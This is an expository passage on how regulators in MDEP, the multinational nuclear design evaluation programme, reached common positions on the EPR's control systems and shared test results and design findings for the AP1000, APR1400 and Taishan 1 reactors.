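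Confidentiality limits public access most for the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. All three technical reports from the group reviewing it are restricted, and the group has published only a common position on the lessons of Fukushima. Independent engineers therefore cannot see the regulators' comparison of the designs or their reasons for treating severe accidents differently. MDEP did publish such comparisons for other reactors, including the EPR.

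Minutes and working papers also stay in the library, so it is hard to tell whether a common position settled a serious disagreement or recorded what everyone already believed. National reviews can be easier to follow. Britain's regulator, for example, published its EPR assessment reports on its website, where readers can check the reasoning behind its decision.

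## Reaching a common position: the control systems of the EPR

Regulators turned a shared concern about the EPR's instrumentation and control into an agreed text. Documents published by national regulators and two versions of a common position, issued ten years apart, show how they did so.

### The procedure

The work began in January 2008, when a technical expert subgroup on the EPR's control systems started meeting. The specialists described the state of the review in their own countries and the problems they had run into, and shared guidance and regulatory decisions. They listed how the designs differed from country to country, looked for the causes, and drafted a text on the points where they agreed.

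The cover page of a common position records whether each regulator supports the text, has no objection to it, or disagrees. The Chinese, Finnish, French, Swedish and British regulators supported MDEP's *Common Positions on the EPR Instrumentation and Controls Design* (2020). India's regulator said only that it had no objection, probably because India's EPR project was still at the siting stage and its design review had not begun. It gave the same answer to MDEP's *Common Position Addressing the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* (2018).

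The working group reported to the Steering Technical Committee, which met three times a year, according to MDEP's *EPR Working Group (EPRWG)* page. Once the committee endorsed a text, MDEP published it with a version number. The text stayed valid until the group updated or archived it, but it was not binding on the regulators that supported it.

No regulator is listed as disagreeing with either text, though they may not all have agreed from the start. According to the EPR group's closure report (MDEP, 2021), differences between national rules sometimes made a common position impossible, or possible only in general terms. In such cases, the group wrote a technical report on the reasons for the differences. One such report compares how countries estimated the radioactivity of the reactor's cooling water, which designers need to know to plan the shielding. The estimates differed because of each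 country's past practice, operating experience and methods, and hardly at all because of the EPR itself.

Technical reports can also record which countries support them. MDEP's *Regulatory Approaches and Criteria Used in the Analysis of Accidents and Transients* (2014) lists five countries in favour and two with no objection. Canada took part in the discussions but appears in neither list, having left the group in 2012.

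Timing made agreement harder as well. A subject that was urgent for one regulator could be premature for another, and the group added caveats where a member's assessment was less advanced. Members also had little time to spare from their national work.

### What was wrong with the original design

The EPR's control systems ran mainly on two computer platforms. Teleperm XS ran the protection system, which shuts the reactor down and starts emergency cooling. SPPA-T2000, a Siemens platform, ran most of the everyday controls and the operators' screens, and provided a second line of automatic protection.

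Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), whose nuclear directorate later became ONR, set out its objections in a letter of 16 April 2009 to EDF and Areva, the two companies seeking British approval. In *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002* (2009), HSE called the design overly complex and warned that this could prevent approval. The two platforms exchanged a great deal of data, and computers in a lower safety class could send permissions and other commands to the protection system. British practice allowed a safety system to send information to less important systems but not to take instructions from them.

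Suppose an ordinary control computer fails and lets the reactor overheat. If that computer can also send signals that block the protection system, the same fault could cause the emergency and prevent the response.

HSE also doubted the companies' reliability figures. They claimed that Teleperm XS would fail no more than once in 100,000 times when needed, and the Siemens platform no more than once in 10,000. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail together is

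1/100,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 1 billion.

Multiplying the two systems' failure rates is valid only if nothing can disable both at once. If a shared fault disabled both once in a million demands, the combined figure would be about a thousand times worse than claimed. HSE noted that the same company had originally developed both platforms and that they were heavily connected. Nuclear standards normally allowed a claim of no better than one failure in 10,000 demands for a single computer-based system. At Sizewell B, an existing British plant, the combined claim for a computer system and a separate system built from simple hardware was one in 10 million. The EPR's designers claimed a figure a hundred times better for two computer systems. When they tested more modest figures, their estimate of the plant's overall risk rose close to or above the limits that HSE used.

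A third objection was that the British design gave operators no displays or manual controls of the highest safety class, in either the main control room or the backup room. The Finnish and American versions of the EPR did have a display system of that class, and the Finnish one also had a backup protection system built from hardware. HSE argued that if other EPRs had these features, it was reasonably practicable to install them in Britain. A regulator that knew about foreign versions of a design could thus point to them when a vendor called an improvement unrealistic.

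### The joint statement of 2 November 2009

The Finnish regulator STUK was the first to raise the matter, in December 2008, according to World Nuclear News. HSE outlined its concerns to the companies at a meeting in Erlangen, Germany, in January 2009 and sent its formal letter in April. The French regulator, ASN, put its own questions to Areva in October.

On 2 November the three regulators made their concerns public in ASN's *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009). They said the original design "doesn't comply with the independence principle" because the connections between its control and safety systems were so complex. They had asked the companies to improve the design, and the companies had agreed to change its architecture. Areva responded that nobody had questioned the actual safety of the EPR and promised to answer ASN's questions by the end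 of the year.

The regulators agreed on the fault but did not prescribe a remedy. They expected the companies to offer similar solutions in the three countries, "although not necessarily identical", with equally high levels of safety. They gave backup systems as an example of where the solutions might differ.

MDEP seems to have had only a supporting role in the statement, which does not mention the programme. ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) describes the statement as the culmination of the British regulator's bilateral discussions with ASN and STUK, and covers MDEP under a separate heading. MDEP's *Common Positions on the EPR Instrumentation and Controls Design* (2010) traces the statement to a meeting of ASN's expert advisory committee in France. The American, Canadian and Chinese regulators, which also belonged to the MDEP subgroup by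 2010, did not sign it.

The programme probably made those direct contacts easier. Finnish and French specialists had been meeting in the subgroup for almost a year when STUK raised its first questions, and British specialists had joined soon after the subgroup began. HSE sent its April letter directly to an official at ASN, and planned to give copies to its MDEP partners, including STUK, the NRC and the French institute IRSN. The regulators had a regular way to learn of each other's doubts. But the three that had to decide soonest about a plant or a design wrote the statement themselves, and MDEP issued its own position 13 months later, on 20 December 2010.

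### How each country settled the problem

Britain's solution is the best documented. By November 2009 EDF and Areva had promised HSE that the protection system would send data to less important systems but, apart from any exceptions they could justify individually, receive none from them. They would also add a backup system that used no computers. HSE's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* lists their new reliability claims:

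| System | Original claim: fails once in | Revised claim: fails once in |
|---|---|---|
| Teleperm XS | 100,000 demands | 10,000 demands |
| Siemens SPPA-T2000 | 10,000 demands | 100 demands |
| Non-computerised backup | not in the design | 1,000 demands |

The three revised figures still multiply to one in a billion, but the claim now depends on three systems, one of which cannot suffer from a software error. The companies still had to show that the systems were different enough to justify multiplying the figures.

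HSE closed its regulatory issue later in 2010. World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator* reported that the companies had also agreed to build important control systems to a higher safety class and to provide controls of the highest class in the main control room. HSE moved the remaining actions to a less serious category but warned that they were "still very challenging".

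The warning proved accurate. ONR's later assessment raised six further issues with the control systems that the companies had to resolve before any safety-related construction could start. One was the need to prove that the backup was different from the computers. Another was that the Siemens platform had become obsolete before anyone had built a British EPR. ONR was satisfied on all six by its March 2013 report, although much of the detailed design did not yet exist.

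In Finland, Areva executive Philippe Knoche said that the regulator had validated the architecture in the spring of 2010. Agreement on the architecture did not complete the design there either. Julin and colleagues described the detailed control systems of Olkiluoto 3 as still under development in 2014.

The risk comparison that MDEP published in 2017 shows how far the three solutions had diverged.

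| Feature | Olkiluoto 3 (Finland) | Flamanville 3 (France) | Hinkley Point C (Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between protection system and ordinary controls | One-way | Two-way, with safety-classified confirmation of operators' commands | One-way |
| Backup if all the computers fail | Hardwired system using programmable logic chips | None; a "hard kernel" on Teleperm XS covers loss of the ordinary controls | Analogue system |
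| Device that chooses between conflicting commands to a pump or valve | Electronic module, plus a second of a different type | Relays | Relays, plus a different device for the backup |
| Controls for severe accidents | One system, independent of the others | Two subsystems, one on each platform | Two subsystems, one on each platform |

France kept a two-way link, which Britain had refused to accept, and dealt with the risk by requiring a separate confirmation of each command. Unlike the other two countries, it did not require a backup for the loss of all computers. The three regulators had agreed that the original design was not independent enough, but not on how much independence it needed. The comparison did not test their prediction of equal safety, which may still be right because there is more than one way to stop a bad command.

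### A standard design with national versions

Regulators began their reviews with what MDEP called "an impression of a standard EPR design", but when they compared their findings, they saw that the control systems differed between Finland, France, Britain and China. (The 2010 version of the common position also includes the United States, which had left by 2020.) The main differences were in the backup systems, the method for choosing between conflicting commands, the safety class of each system, and how far the regulators trusted digital platforms to carry out safety functions.

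MDEP attributed the differences between the EPRs' control systems to regulators' expectations, customers' preferences and the choices of the company that designed the systems, which was not always Areva. The 2017 risk comparison adds the date each project began, which determined the generation of equipment on sale. Olkiluoto and Flamanville used an older version of the Siemens platform than Hinkley Point C.

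The British case shows how quickly versions of a standard design can diverge. During its British assessment, HSE noted that the control architecture submitted was identical to Flamanville's. The companies had asked for this, presumably to avoid designing it twice. Four years later the British version had one-way links, an analogue backup and a new display system. China's Taishan plant, by contrast, has the same type of hard kernel as Flamanville.

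The two versions of the common position suggest that the regulators gradually gave up hope of reversing the differences between the designs. In 2010 the first of their seven positions was a promise to coordinate their decisions, as far as possible, "to support standardization" of the control systems, and the document's stated purposes included standardising new reactors. By May 2020 both were gone. The later version only notes in its introduction that the regulators had communicated to find out why the designs differed. By then the Finnish and French plants were largely built, so there was little left to standardise.

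The rest of the 2020 text contains eight positions. The regulators agreed that simplicity is fundamental to a reliable safety system and that parts of the original EPR design lacked independence. They had found no significant problem with the Teleperm XS platform or, so far, with the software written for it. This last finding is weaker than it looks because the countries had reviewed the platform and software in varying detail. A footnote adds that the software was not yet available for the British regulator to review, although Britain supported the position.

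They had also become more cautious about backup systems. In 2010 they called backups an effective way to strengthen defence in depth, provided they were properly qualified and met the rules. In 2020 they added that a backup must not make the whole arrangement too complicated to maintain. Experience had shown that when several safety systems failed from one cause, it was usually a mistake in maintenance or calibration, and less often a design error. Each extra system gives technicians more to maintain and calibrate. The new condition places a real limit on the British and Finnish remedy, although both countries supported the text.

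Two of the positions were new. The first concerned links between the control systems and the rest of the plant, such as the ventilation that keeps the computers cool. Two systems can affect each other through a shared room or power supply even if no cable connects them. The second concerned less important control systems that could interfere with more important equipment, for example by drawing power from the same supply. The regulators had asked for design changes to prevent this.

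The second version was published after the subgroup had closed. According to MDEP's *EPRWG Programme Plan 2020-2022* (2020), the members agreed to close it at the end of 2019, together with the subgroup on risk analysis, because both had completed their programmes.

### From the EPR to general positions

Some of the EPR's problems were likely to come up in any reactor with digital controls. The EPR specialists passed these on to MDEP's separate group on digital instrumentation and control, which included regulators with no interest in the EPR. This led to three of that group's common positions.

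The first, in March 2013, was on simplicity. Regulators had found the EPR's control systems complex but had few rules they could cite against this complexity, because nobody had an objective definition of "simple". They could only check for the effects, for example by asking whether engineers could test the system thoroughly and prove that it would always respond in the same way. Designers should care, according to the general position, because complexity leads to more faults, makes them harder to find and correct, and makes the outcome of licensing less certain.

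A position on industrial digital devices of limited functionality followed in July 2014. These devices are small programmable parts inside equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. Manufacturers often design them for general industry, and a plant may contain a great many. The same programming error in all of them could defeat the separation between otherwise independent safety systems. When the EPR projects began, regulators had little or no guidance on such devices. The position gave them criteria for deciding when a plant could use one.

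The third position, in July 2017, dealt with spurious actuation, in which equipment starts, stops or moves when it should not. A valve that opens unexpectedly can put a plant in a condition that nobody has analysed. A digital system can give a clear command at the wrong time, though reviewers had often treated a safety system's failure to act as the main danger. EPR reviewers found spurious actuation one of their hardest problems, because a control specialist may not know how the valve affects the plant, and a cooling specialist may not know how the computer could fail. They recommended review by multidisciplinary teams.

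MDEP's 2020 text presents all three as results of the EPR work. The EPR subgroup clearly asked for the first two in 2010, but its request was not the only reason for them. MDEP's *Technical Report on the Relational Structure of the Digital Instrumentation and Controls* (2016) explains that the digital group chose its subjects based on new designs in general, problems that members met in their own work, and the need for a shared understanding. Regulators and technical support organisations from 13 countries supported that report. By then the group had produced positions on 12 subjects, including software faults that disable several systems and communication between systems of different safety classes, and was drafting a thirteenth on spurious actuation. Each country decides through its own procedures whether to adopt the positions.

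The position on simplicity came more than two years after the EPR group's request, and the one on small devices came three and a half years after it. Reviewers of the EPR had to make most of their decisions without these positions, which mainly helped regulators whose reviews came later.

### Comparing the risk estimates

The risk comparison, a technical report, was the EPR group's most detailed attempt to explain national differences. Confidentiality limited the report, but it includes enough numbers to show where the national estimates differed. The figures below give the expected number of accidents with core damage per 100 million years of operation. They cover failures inside the plant while it is running at power and exclude hazards such as fires and earthquakes.

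| Cause | Flamanville 3 | Olkiluoto 3 | British EPR | American EPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of grid power | 14 | 13 | 15 | 12 |
| Loss of cooling for other equipment | 8.8 | 1.9 | 12 | 3.6 |
| Medium-sized coolant leak | 3.6 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Burst steam generator tube | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| All internal causes, including others | 48 | 48 | 53 | 29 |

The totals correspond to one accident in roughly 2 to 3.5 million years. All are far below the Finnish and American regulators' limits for core damage (1,000 and 10,000 on the same scale), although those limits also cover hazards that the table leaves out.

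MDEP reasonably concluded that the agreement on the totals and main causes gave reasonable confidence in the studies, but the four studies were not independent. All four developed from work on the basic design completed in 1999. The American study drew on the Finnish one, and the British drew at least partly on the other three. They also shared an assumption about loss of grid power, the largest or joint largest cause in each. An EPR has four main emergency diesel generators and two backup ones of a different type. All four studies allowed for a single fault that disabled the four main generators, or the two backups, but none allowed for one that disabled all six. If that assumption is too optimistic, all four totals are too low.

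The identical totals for France and Finland are partly a coincidence. About a quarter of the Finnish total comes from accidents during planned shutdowns, a category that the other studies do not list. Most of that quarter comes from shared faults in the control systems. More of the French total comes from the reactor failing to shut down on demand, and it has a separate entry for spurious commands.

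The estimated risk of core damage from coolant leaks depends heavily on the choice of data. The French estimate is about 40 times the American one, mostly because the analysts expected pipes to break at different rates. Julin and colleagues found that the chance of core damage once a leak had occurred was similar in all four studies. The British and American studies took their pipe-break frequencies from an American report, while Flamanville's came from French research and Olkiluoto's from German research. Small differences in the design could not explain the gap, and MDEP could not say which data were most representative.

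The plants themselves differed in how they handled a burst steam generator tube. At Olkiluoto, sensors detect radioactivity in the steam, the reactor shuts down automatically about 15 seconds after the break, and the plant isolates the damaged steam generator within ten minutes. The French and British studies assumed that operators would do this by hand and finish after about an hour.

The comparison also drew attention to figures that looked wrong. The British estimate for a single burst tube was about a hundred times lower than the Finnish and American ones. In a later version for Hinkley Point C, the figure rose 28-fold after a correction to the British model. The Finnish study gave a lower chance of core damage after two tubes burst than after one, which makes little sense, and the report marked it for review. MDEP does not claim that the comparison uncovered the British error, but a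 reviewer who sees only one study cannot easily notice such a discrepancy.

Throughout the exercise, the studies modelled the control systems differently, with different assumptions about software failures, shared faults and unwanted commands. The plants also had different control systems to begin with. These design differences had prevented a single solution in 2009, and they also made it harder to compare the resulting risks.

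### Fukushima and the limits of agreement

After a tsunami cut off power and cooling to several reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, every regulator had to answer the same question about the EPR. All seven members of MDEP's EPR group (China, Finland, France, India, Sweden, Britain and the United States) support its *Common Position Addressing Fukushima Daiichi-Related Issues* (2015). They reached unanimity by keeping most of the text general. Some had not finished their reviews, so the document offers only "common preliminary approaches" and general expectations for new plants.

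The text does contain one pointed technical finding. Most of the EPR's safety functions need electricity, so after an extreme natural event the plant could reach a "cliff edge" within a few hours, beyond which conditions quickly become much worse. But the text attributes the finding only to "those regulators who have made safety findings", which let the others support it without having checked. The companies had proposed improvements, and the regulators wanted more detail before giving final approval.

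The recommendations leave the difficult details open. A plant should be able to cope with a long loss of power for "an adequate length of time", with no number of hours specified. It should also have provisions to keep the containment building from bursting, "for example" by venting gas or spraying water. This wording allows for differences between the EPRs, since Olkiluoto 3 has a system for venting the containment and the others did not all need one.

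The regulators promised to update the text with their conclusions after completing their reviews. When the EPR group closed in 2021, its list of publications still had the 2015 version, which contained the preliminary approaches. By then, the group on the Chinese HPR1000 had issued MDEP's *Common Position Addressing Fukushima Daiichi NPP Accident-Related Issues* (2020), which all four of the group's members (Argentina, China, South Africa and Britain) supported.

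## Using another country's tests and findings: the AP1000 and APR1400

A common position records what regulators think, but each regulator still needs evidence before it can license a plant. Some of that evidence may already exist in another country. A regulator can use another regulator's findings in its own decisions, which regulators call "reliance", but it must still judge whether the foreign work was sound and whether it applies to the plant under review. MDEP's members worked out the conditions for reliance in most detail for commissioning tests, which a licensee runs on a newly built plant before normal operation.

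### Testing only the first plant

At a workshop in China in June 2013, the EPR's vendors and owners suggested that if the first EPR passed certain commissioning tests, later ones could use the results instead of repeating the tests, according to MDEP's *Technical Report on First-Plant-Only-Tests (FPOT) Considered for EPR* (2018). These tests need special instruments, take a long time or put heavy loads on the equipment. The EPR regulators surveyed each other on the conditions they would set and drafted a common position. By early 2016 the groups on other reactors had decided the draft suited their designs too, so MDEP published it as a general text that May.

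All members supported the revised version, MDEP's *Common Position addressing First-Plant-Only-Tests (FPOT)* (2018). It defines a first-of-a-kind test as one that examines a new feature or concept and has never been performed before, even in a factory. A first-plant-only test is a first-of-a-kind test that is performed only on the first unit of a design, with the result credited to later units. The main condition is that the units are similar enough that any differences would not affect the result.

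A test of workmanship at one plant can never replace the same test at another, because checking that technicians installed a valve correctly in one plant gives no information about the same valve in the other. By contrast, if water circulates without pumps through the pipes in one plant, it should do so in every plant with the same pipe arrangement.

The licensee of the later plant must assess the foreign test and conclude that the result is valid for its own unit before asking its regulator to credit the test, and the regulator can refuse. The common position allows regulators to credit a test if the licensee meets all 21 of its preconditions. A project that begins after the test can't send witnesses, so its licensee must take extra care over access to data and records.

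### Chinese tests credited at Vogtle

The AP1000 was the first full trial of these rules. Its standard design calls for seven tests on the first plant only and two on each of the first three plants. Sanmen 1 in China passed all nine, and Sanmen 2 and Haiyang 1 passed the two required on all three plants.

Southern Nuclear, the licensee of Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, originally planned to run the tests itself. According to *Licensing Approach for First Plant Only Tests / First Three Plant Tests*, a set of slides on the NRC's website, the licences set conditions on these tests, although the safety report described them as unnecessary on later plants. Between August 2018 and July 2019, Southern Nuclear asked the NRC four times to credit the Chinese results. The NRC approved each request within about six months.

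| Test | What it examined | Chinese units | NRC approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-containment water tank heat-up | How the tank warms as it absorbs heat from the reactor | Sanmen 1 | 22 January 2019 |
| Reactor vessel internals vibration | Shaking of the structures inside the vessel | Sanmen 1 | 22 January 2019 |
| Core makeup tank heated recirculation | Flow between the reactor and its emergency water tanks | Sanmen 1 and 2, Haiyang 1 | 22 January 2019 |
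| Automatic depressurisation blowdown | Release of pressure from the cooling circuit | Sanmen 1 and 2, Haiyang 1 | 22 October 2019 |
| Passive heat removal by natural circulation | Cooling through the emergency heat exchanger without pumps | Sanmen 1 | 10 December 2019 |
| Steam generator natural circulation | Cooling through the steam generators without pumps | Sanmen 1 | 10 December 2019 |
| Control rods out of bank | Effect of rods out of line with their group | Sanmen 1 | 10 December 2019 |
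| Load follow | Changes of power to match demand | Sanmen 1 | 10 December 2019 |
| Pressuriser surge line stratification | Layers of hotter and cooler water in a connecting pipe | Sanmen 1 | 2 January 2020 |

MDEP's *Technical Report on Lessons Learnt from Implementation of the Common Position* (2021) compares these approvals with the 21 preconditions.

| No. | Precondition | Result at Vogtle |
|---|---|---|
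| 1.1 | Licensee's assessment of whether it can credit the test | Met |
| 1.2 | Licensee's own approval before it applies | Met |
| 2.1 | Reasons for testing only one plant, with a cost-benefit analysis | Partly met: reasons but no analysis |
| 2.2 | Proof that differences between the units do not affect the result | Met |
| 2.3 | Statement of the possible harm if the units are less alike than claimed | Met |
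| 2.4 | Consideration of a simpler test for later units | Did not apply |
| 2.5 | Independent expert panel for tests of critical safety functions | Not met |
| 2.6 | Adequate quality assurance, including instrument calibration | Met |
| 2.7 | List of physical checks that support the result | Did not apply |
| 2.8 | List of critical measurements, calculations and verification methods | Met |
| 2.9 | Documented controls on translation | Met |
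| 3.1 | Licensee's access to all necessary data | Met |
| 3.2 | Submission of the justification and test documents to the regulator | Met in purpose: the NRC read test reports without taking copies |
| 3.3 | Regulator's access to other relevant data | Met |
| 4.1 | Record of the test in the later unit's commissioning programme | Did not apply |
| 4.2 | Test programme covering scope, acceptance criteria, deviations and uncertainties | Met |
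| 4.3 | Chance for the licensee and regulator to witness the test | Partly met |
| 4.4 | Repetition on every unit of tests of manufacturing and installation | Did not apply, though MDEP's summary also lists it as met |
| 5.1 | Vendor's statement that later units need not repeat the test | Not met |
| 5.2 | Baseline data for periodic tests during operation | Did not apply |
| 5.3 | Consideration of the experience that operators would miss | Not met |

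For each test, Southern Nuclear compared the plants as built and found no difference that would change the result. The vendor had bought much of the equipment for the first six AP1000 units, which probably helped keep them alike. The NRC found that the quality controls on the Chinese tests were consistent with its own rules. Language caused some communication problems, but the official test documents were in English, and the Chinese translations were only for reference.

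Two Southern Nuclear employees watched testing at Sanmen 2, including the core makeup tank test, and NRC inspectors saw several tests at Sanmen. Neither organisation could witness all the tests, because the pre-operational tests had already finished when Southern Nuclear decided to seek credit for them. By then it was also too late to appoint an expert panel to oversee them.

Vogtle did not qualify under a strict reading of the common position. The NRC could approve the requests anyway because the position is not binding and American regulations require neither a panel nor a vendor's statement. The missing panel is the more serious gap, since no other precondition calls for an independent opinion on whether the results apply abroad. The vendor's statement would have covered any unexpected behaviour, even in a test that met its acceptance criteria. The NRC's own review of the test reports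 made up for some of what was missing.

The AP1000 group concluded that the unmet preconditions had not been necessary for safety. It recommended making the panel optional and relaxing the requirement for a vendor's statement. It also recommended deleting the precondition on operators' experience, because operators learn enough from their training and the remaining tests. On the cost-benefit analysis, it observed that "it always costs less not to do the test". Only the Chinese, Indian and American regulators took part in this evaluation, and one of them, the American NRC, had made the decision under study. But the group asked for evidence from other designs before MDEP revised the text.

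### Condensate that might not return

Regulators can also use the doubts that other regulators raise about a design. The AP1000's emergency cooling depends on a heat exchanger in a large water tank inside the containment building. After an accident in which the cooling circuit stays intact, the heat exchanger transfers the reactor's heat to the water in the tank, which eventually boils. The steam condenses on the inside of the steel containment shell, which air and water cool from the outside, and gutters carry the condensate back to the tank. Westinghouse claimed that this cycle could continue indefinitely.

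Some of the water, however, condenses on other structures or drains into the basement. If the tank loses too much water, the level falls below the top of the heat exchanger, which gradually stops working. Westinghouse had assumed that 95% of the condensate would return, and ONR asked for evidence. With a 95% return, the tank loses 5 tonnes for every 100 tonnes that boil away, but with a 90% return it loses 10 tonnes, so the level falls twice as fast.

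At the end of 2011 ONR required Westinghouse either to prove that the tank could cool the heat exchanger for 72 hours or to change the design. MDEP's *Common Position on AP1000 In-containment Refuelling Water Storage Tank (IRWST) Condensate Return* (2018) describes what followed. ONR informed the other regulators through the AP1000 group. Westinghouse then paused its British application until 2014, but it kept working on the problem for its American and Chinese projects. ONR later recorded that Westinghouse had accepted that the concern applied to every AP1000.

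Engineers listed everything that could affect the return of condensate and found that the flow of a thin film of water down the containment wall was important but poorly understood. They ran physical tests of this flow, then modified the crane girder and a stiffening ring on the wall, improved the gutter and added downspouts. Westinghouse also lowered the limit on blocked tubes in the heat exchanger from 8% to 5% and developed new calculations of how the reactor would cool.

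The NRC reviewed the new analysis first. Through the AP1000 group, it explained its check calculations to the other regulators and told them what its audits of Westinghouse's documents had found. The Chinese regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA), shared its conclusions and reported on the modifications at Sanmen and Haiyang. By 2016 the American, British and Chinese regulators had each concluded that no significant concerns remained. The experiments, analysis and design changes were the same in all three countries.

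The regulators accepted that the system could keep the plant safe for at least 72 hours without extra water, and that simple actions by operators could keep it safe for longer. This was a more modest claim than the original.

This is strong evidence for the value of a second review. The NRC had received the same evidence on the passive cooling system and certified the amended design at about the time ONR raised the issue. If ONR had simply accepted the American approval, it might not have asked the question. MDEP's contribution is harder to judge. MDEP calls its working group "vital" to the common solution, but Westinghouse also had good commercial reasons to want one.

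### Explosive valves

The AP1000 also relies on 12 squib valves, in which an explosive charge drives a piston through a metal cap and lets fluid pass. Four release pressure from the cooling circuit, four let water flow from the tank into the reactor, and four recirculate water that has collected at the bottom of the containment. A squib valve needs refurbishment after each use, so operators cannot routinely test it by opening and closing it. Boiling water reactors already used squib valves, but the AP1000's were larger and more complex.

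The American, British, Canadian and Chinese regulators had no experience with valves like these, so they wrote design principles together. MDEP published them in December 2010. Under these principles, a designer should, for example, consider whether another type of valve would work, establish the conditions the valve must survive, and plan how to inspect it.

Testing then revealed several faults, which MDEP's *Technical Report on AP1000 Squib Valves Design, Construction, Qualification, and Testing Experience* (2018) describes. NNSA inspectors watched an 8-inch valve fail two immersion tests because water leaked inside. The manufacturer replaced a seal, improved the sealing surface and changed the tightening procedure, and the valve passed the third test. Corrosion damaged an electrical conduit during another series of tests. A 14-inch valve failed to open because its explosive cartridge misfired,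 which the companies traced to the distribution of particle sizes in the powder. They changed how the manufacturer made the powder and the cartridge.

NNSA also found that some cable connectors and position switches would last only 20 years in a plant designed for 60. The Chinese licensees promised to deal with this through maintenance. When pipes next to some of the valves at Sanmen 1 vibrated more than the general limit allowed, the vendor ran further vibration tests on the igniters, and the igniters passed.

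The regulators held calls about the tests, and the NRC shared its inspection results at MDEP meetings. Chinese inspectors joined an NRC inspection, and the two regulators witnessed the final pressure test of the first valve together. Much of this co-operation was bilateral. MDEP notes that regulators exchanged project managers and inspectors under separate agreements and then reported what they had learned to the AP1000 group.

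National requirements still differed. The American engineering code had few rules for large squib valves, so the NRC wrote its own and made them a condition of the AP1000 licences. Before operation, a licensee must fire a sample of at least 20% of the charges and, if one fails, discard every charge from the same batch. It must also examine each valve every two years and take it apart at least once every ten years. The American code adopted similar rules in its 2012 edition.

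The regulators had shared the test failures and the repairs, but Britain's ONR still required more justification. It set Westinghouse seven actions, including giving evidence for choosing squib valves at all, and Westinghouse responded with a separate safety case for the valves. ONR accepted the AP1000 in 2017 with the same valve design as the other countries, but left six findings for any future British licensee to resolve.

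### Reactor coolant pumps

China's regulator had the strongest influence on the AP1000's coolant pumps because Chinese plants needed them first. Each pump's motor sits in a sealed casing, so the pump doesn't need the shaft seal where an ordinary pump can leak. Nobody had built sealed pumps of this type so large. Their heavy flywheels keep water moving through the core for a while after the power fails.

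Tests of the AP1000 reactor coolant pumps began in September 2009. At first the manufacturer divided the engineering and endurance tests between two pumps instead of running them all on one. When engineers later took a pump apart, they found damaged impeller blades and bearings, and pitting and heat damage on the part that presses against the bearing. MDEP's *Technical Report on Lessons Learnt with AP1000 Reactor Coolant Pumps* (2018) records changes to the materials, the bearing design, the manufacturing process and how the pumps operate.

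The companies had been confident too early. The Atomic Insights blog post *Diseconomy of scale* cites an April 2012 trade magazine report that two pumps had completed 500 hours of testing and would leave the factory by June. In May 2013 the manufacturer, Curtiss-Wright, sent a formal defect report about an impeller. The first batch did not leave until November 2015.

NNSA had opened an office in the United States to inspect suppliers. In 2012 it rejected the manufacturer's argument that slight wear after 500 hours of operation was compatible with a 60-year life. In February 2015 it barred delivery until the prototype had passed at least 15 specified tests, including tests of how it handled a loss of power and a loss of external cooling water. An NNSA observer had joined an NRC inspection of the factory in 2014, and in 2015 the two regulators inspected the repeat tests together. They found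 the test plan satisfactory, but three measuring instruments were overdue for calibration and the manufacturer had not labelled them as overdue. The inspectors blamed the earlier problems on weak design and manufacturing controls, poor oversight of subcontractors and insufficient attention to quality.

American plants used similar pumps and so benefited from the Chinese ban, although the NRC had not imposed it. The British AP1000 design had a different kind of motor, in which coolant flows through the windings, so the test results would have been much less useful to ONR.

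### Hydrogen and other national differences

Regulators sometimes kept different arrangements even when they understood each other's reasons. If a reactor core overheats badly, its metal cladding reacts with steam and produces hydrogen, which can burn or explode inside the containment. Passive recombiners reduce this danger by using a catalyst to combine the hydrogen with oxygen, and they need no power.

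The AP1000 group issued a technical report on hydrogen control in September 2020. According to MDEP, the report sets out a common understanding of the requirements and the differences between the designs proposed in China, India and the United States, including their use of passive recombiners. The group did not try to choose the best version. Its members had found that one country's regulations might state only the result a plant must achieve, while another's prescribed the method. In many cases, such differences could require the design to change from one country to the next.

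The group also dropped a planned common position on debris that could block the filters protecting the emergency cooling system after a pipe break. Most members' designs were already too far advanced by December 2019, and the AP1000 contains little of the fibrous material that causes the problem. The group on the Korean APR1400 did agree on a position on the same subject.

### The APR1400 and a new regulator

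The APR1400 group shows how a country new to nuclear power could draw on experienced regulators. Finland, Korea, the United States and the United Arab Emirates formed the group in August 2012. Finland left after a planned fourth reactor at Olkiluoto was cancelled in 2015. By 2021 the Emirates' regulator, the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR), was leading the group.

One of its common positions concerned spacer grids, the metal frames that hold fuel rods apart so that water can flow between them. Radiation can weaken a grid over the life of the fuel, and an earthquake or a large pipe break could then crush it. Testing a new grid would overestimate the strength of a used one, so the regulators agreed that applicants must account for the loss. MDEP describes the method all three regulators had approved, which was to test grids and complete fuel assemblies, then recalculate how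 the APR1400's fuel would respond to an earthquake or a loss of coolant.

Another common position dealt with the fuel, which conducts heat less well as the reactor uses it. Some older computer programs did not account for this and could underestimate fuel temperatures. The regulators wanted applicants to replace these programs. In the meantime, applicants could add a penalty to the calculated temperature and oxidation of the cladding.

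Such agreements help a new regulator a good deal. FANR could compare its reasoning with that of the regulators in Korea, which knew the design best, and the United States, which was reviewing it separately. The group also compared FANR's requirements for risk studies with those of the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety. It published the three regulators' assessments of what would happen if a molten core reached the concrete beneath it.

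The NRC certified the design, and Korea licensed three units of its own. FANR wrote its own safety evaluation and licensed the first two units at Barakah. This suggests that co-operation did not replace a national review in the Emirates, although Jaczko had feared it might in a country new to nuclear power. But a published evaluation does not show how much of the analysis FANR did independently, or whether FANR would have found the same problems without help.

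### Taishan 1

The EPR regulators first applied the rules on first-plant-only tests at Taishan 1 in China, the first EPR to operate. Areva had proposed four candidates for such tests. The most important one was to measure vibration of the structures inside the reactor vessel. The companies had planned to run it at Olkiluoto 3, but delays in Finland put Taishan ahead.

British, Finnish and French regulators observed the test in March 2017, with staff from the electricity companies building EPRs in their countries. MDEP reports that NNSA shared its inspection process and results "in a very open manner". The visitors examined how the team ran the test and controlled its quality, and left the technical adequacy of the test and its data for later review. They found no fundamental reason other plants should not use the results, provided each licensee justified doing so to its own regulator.

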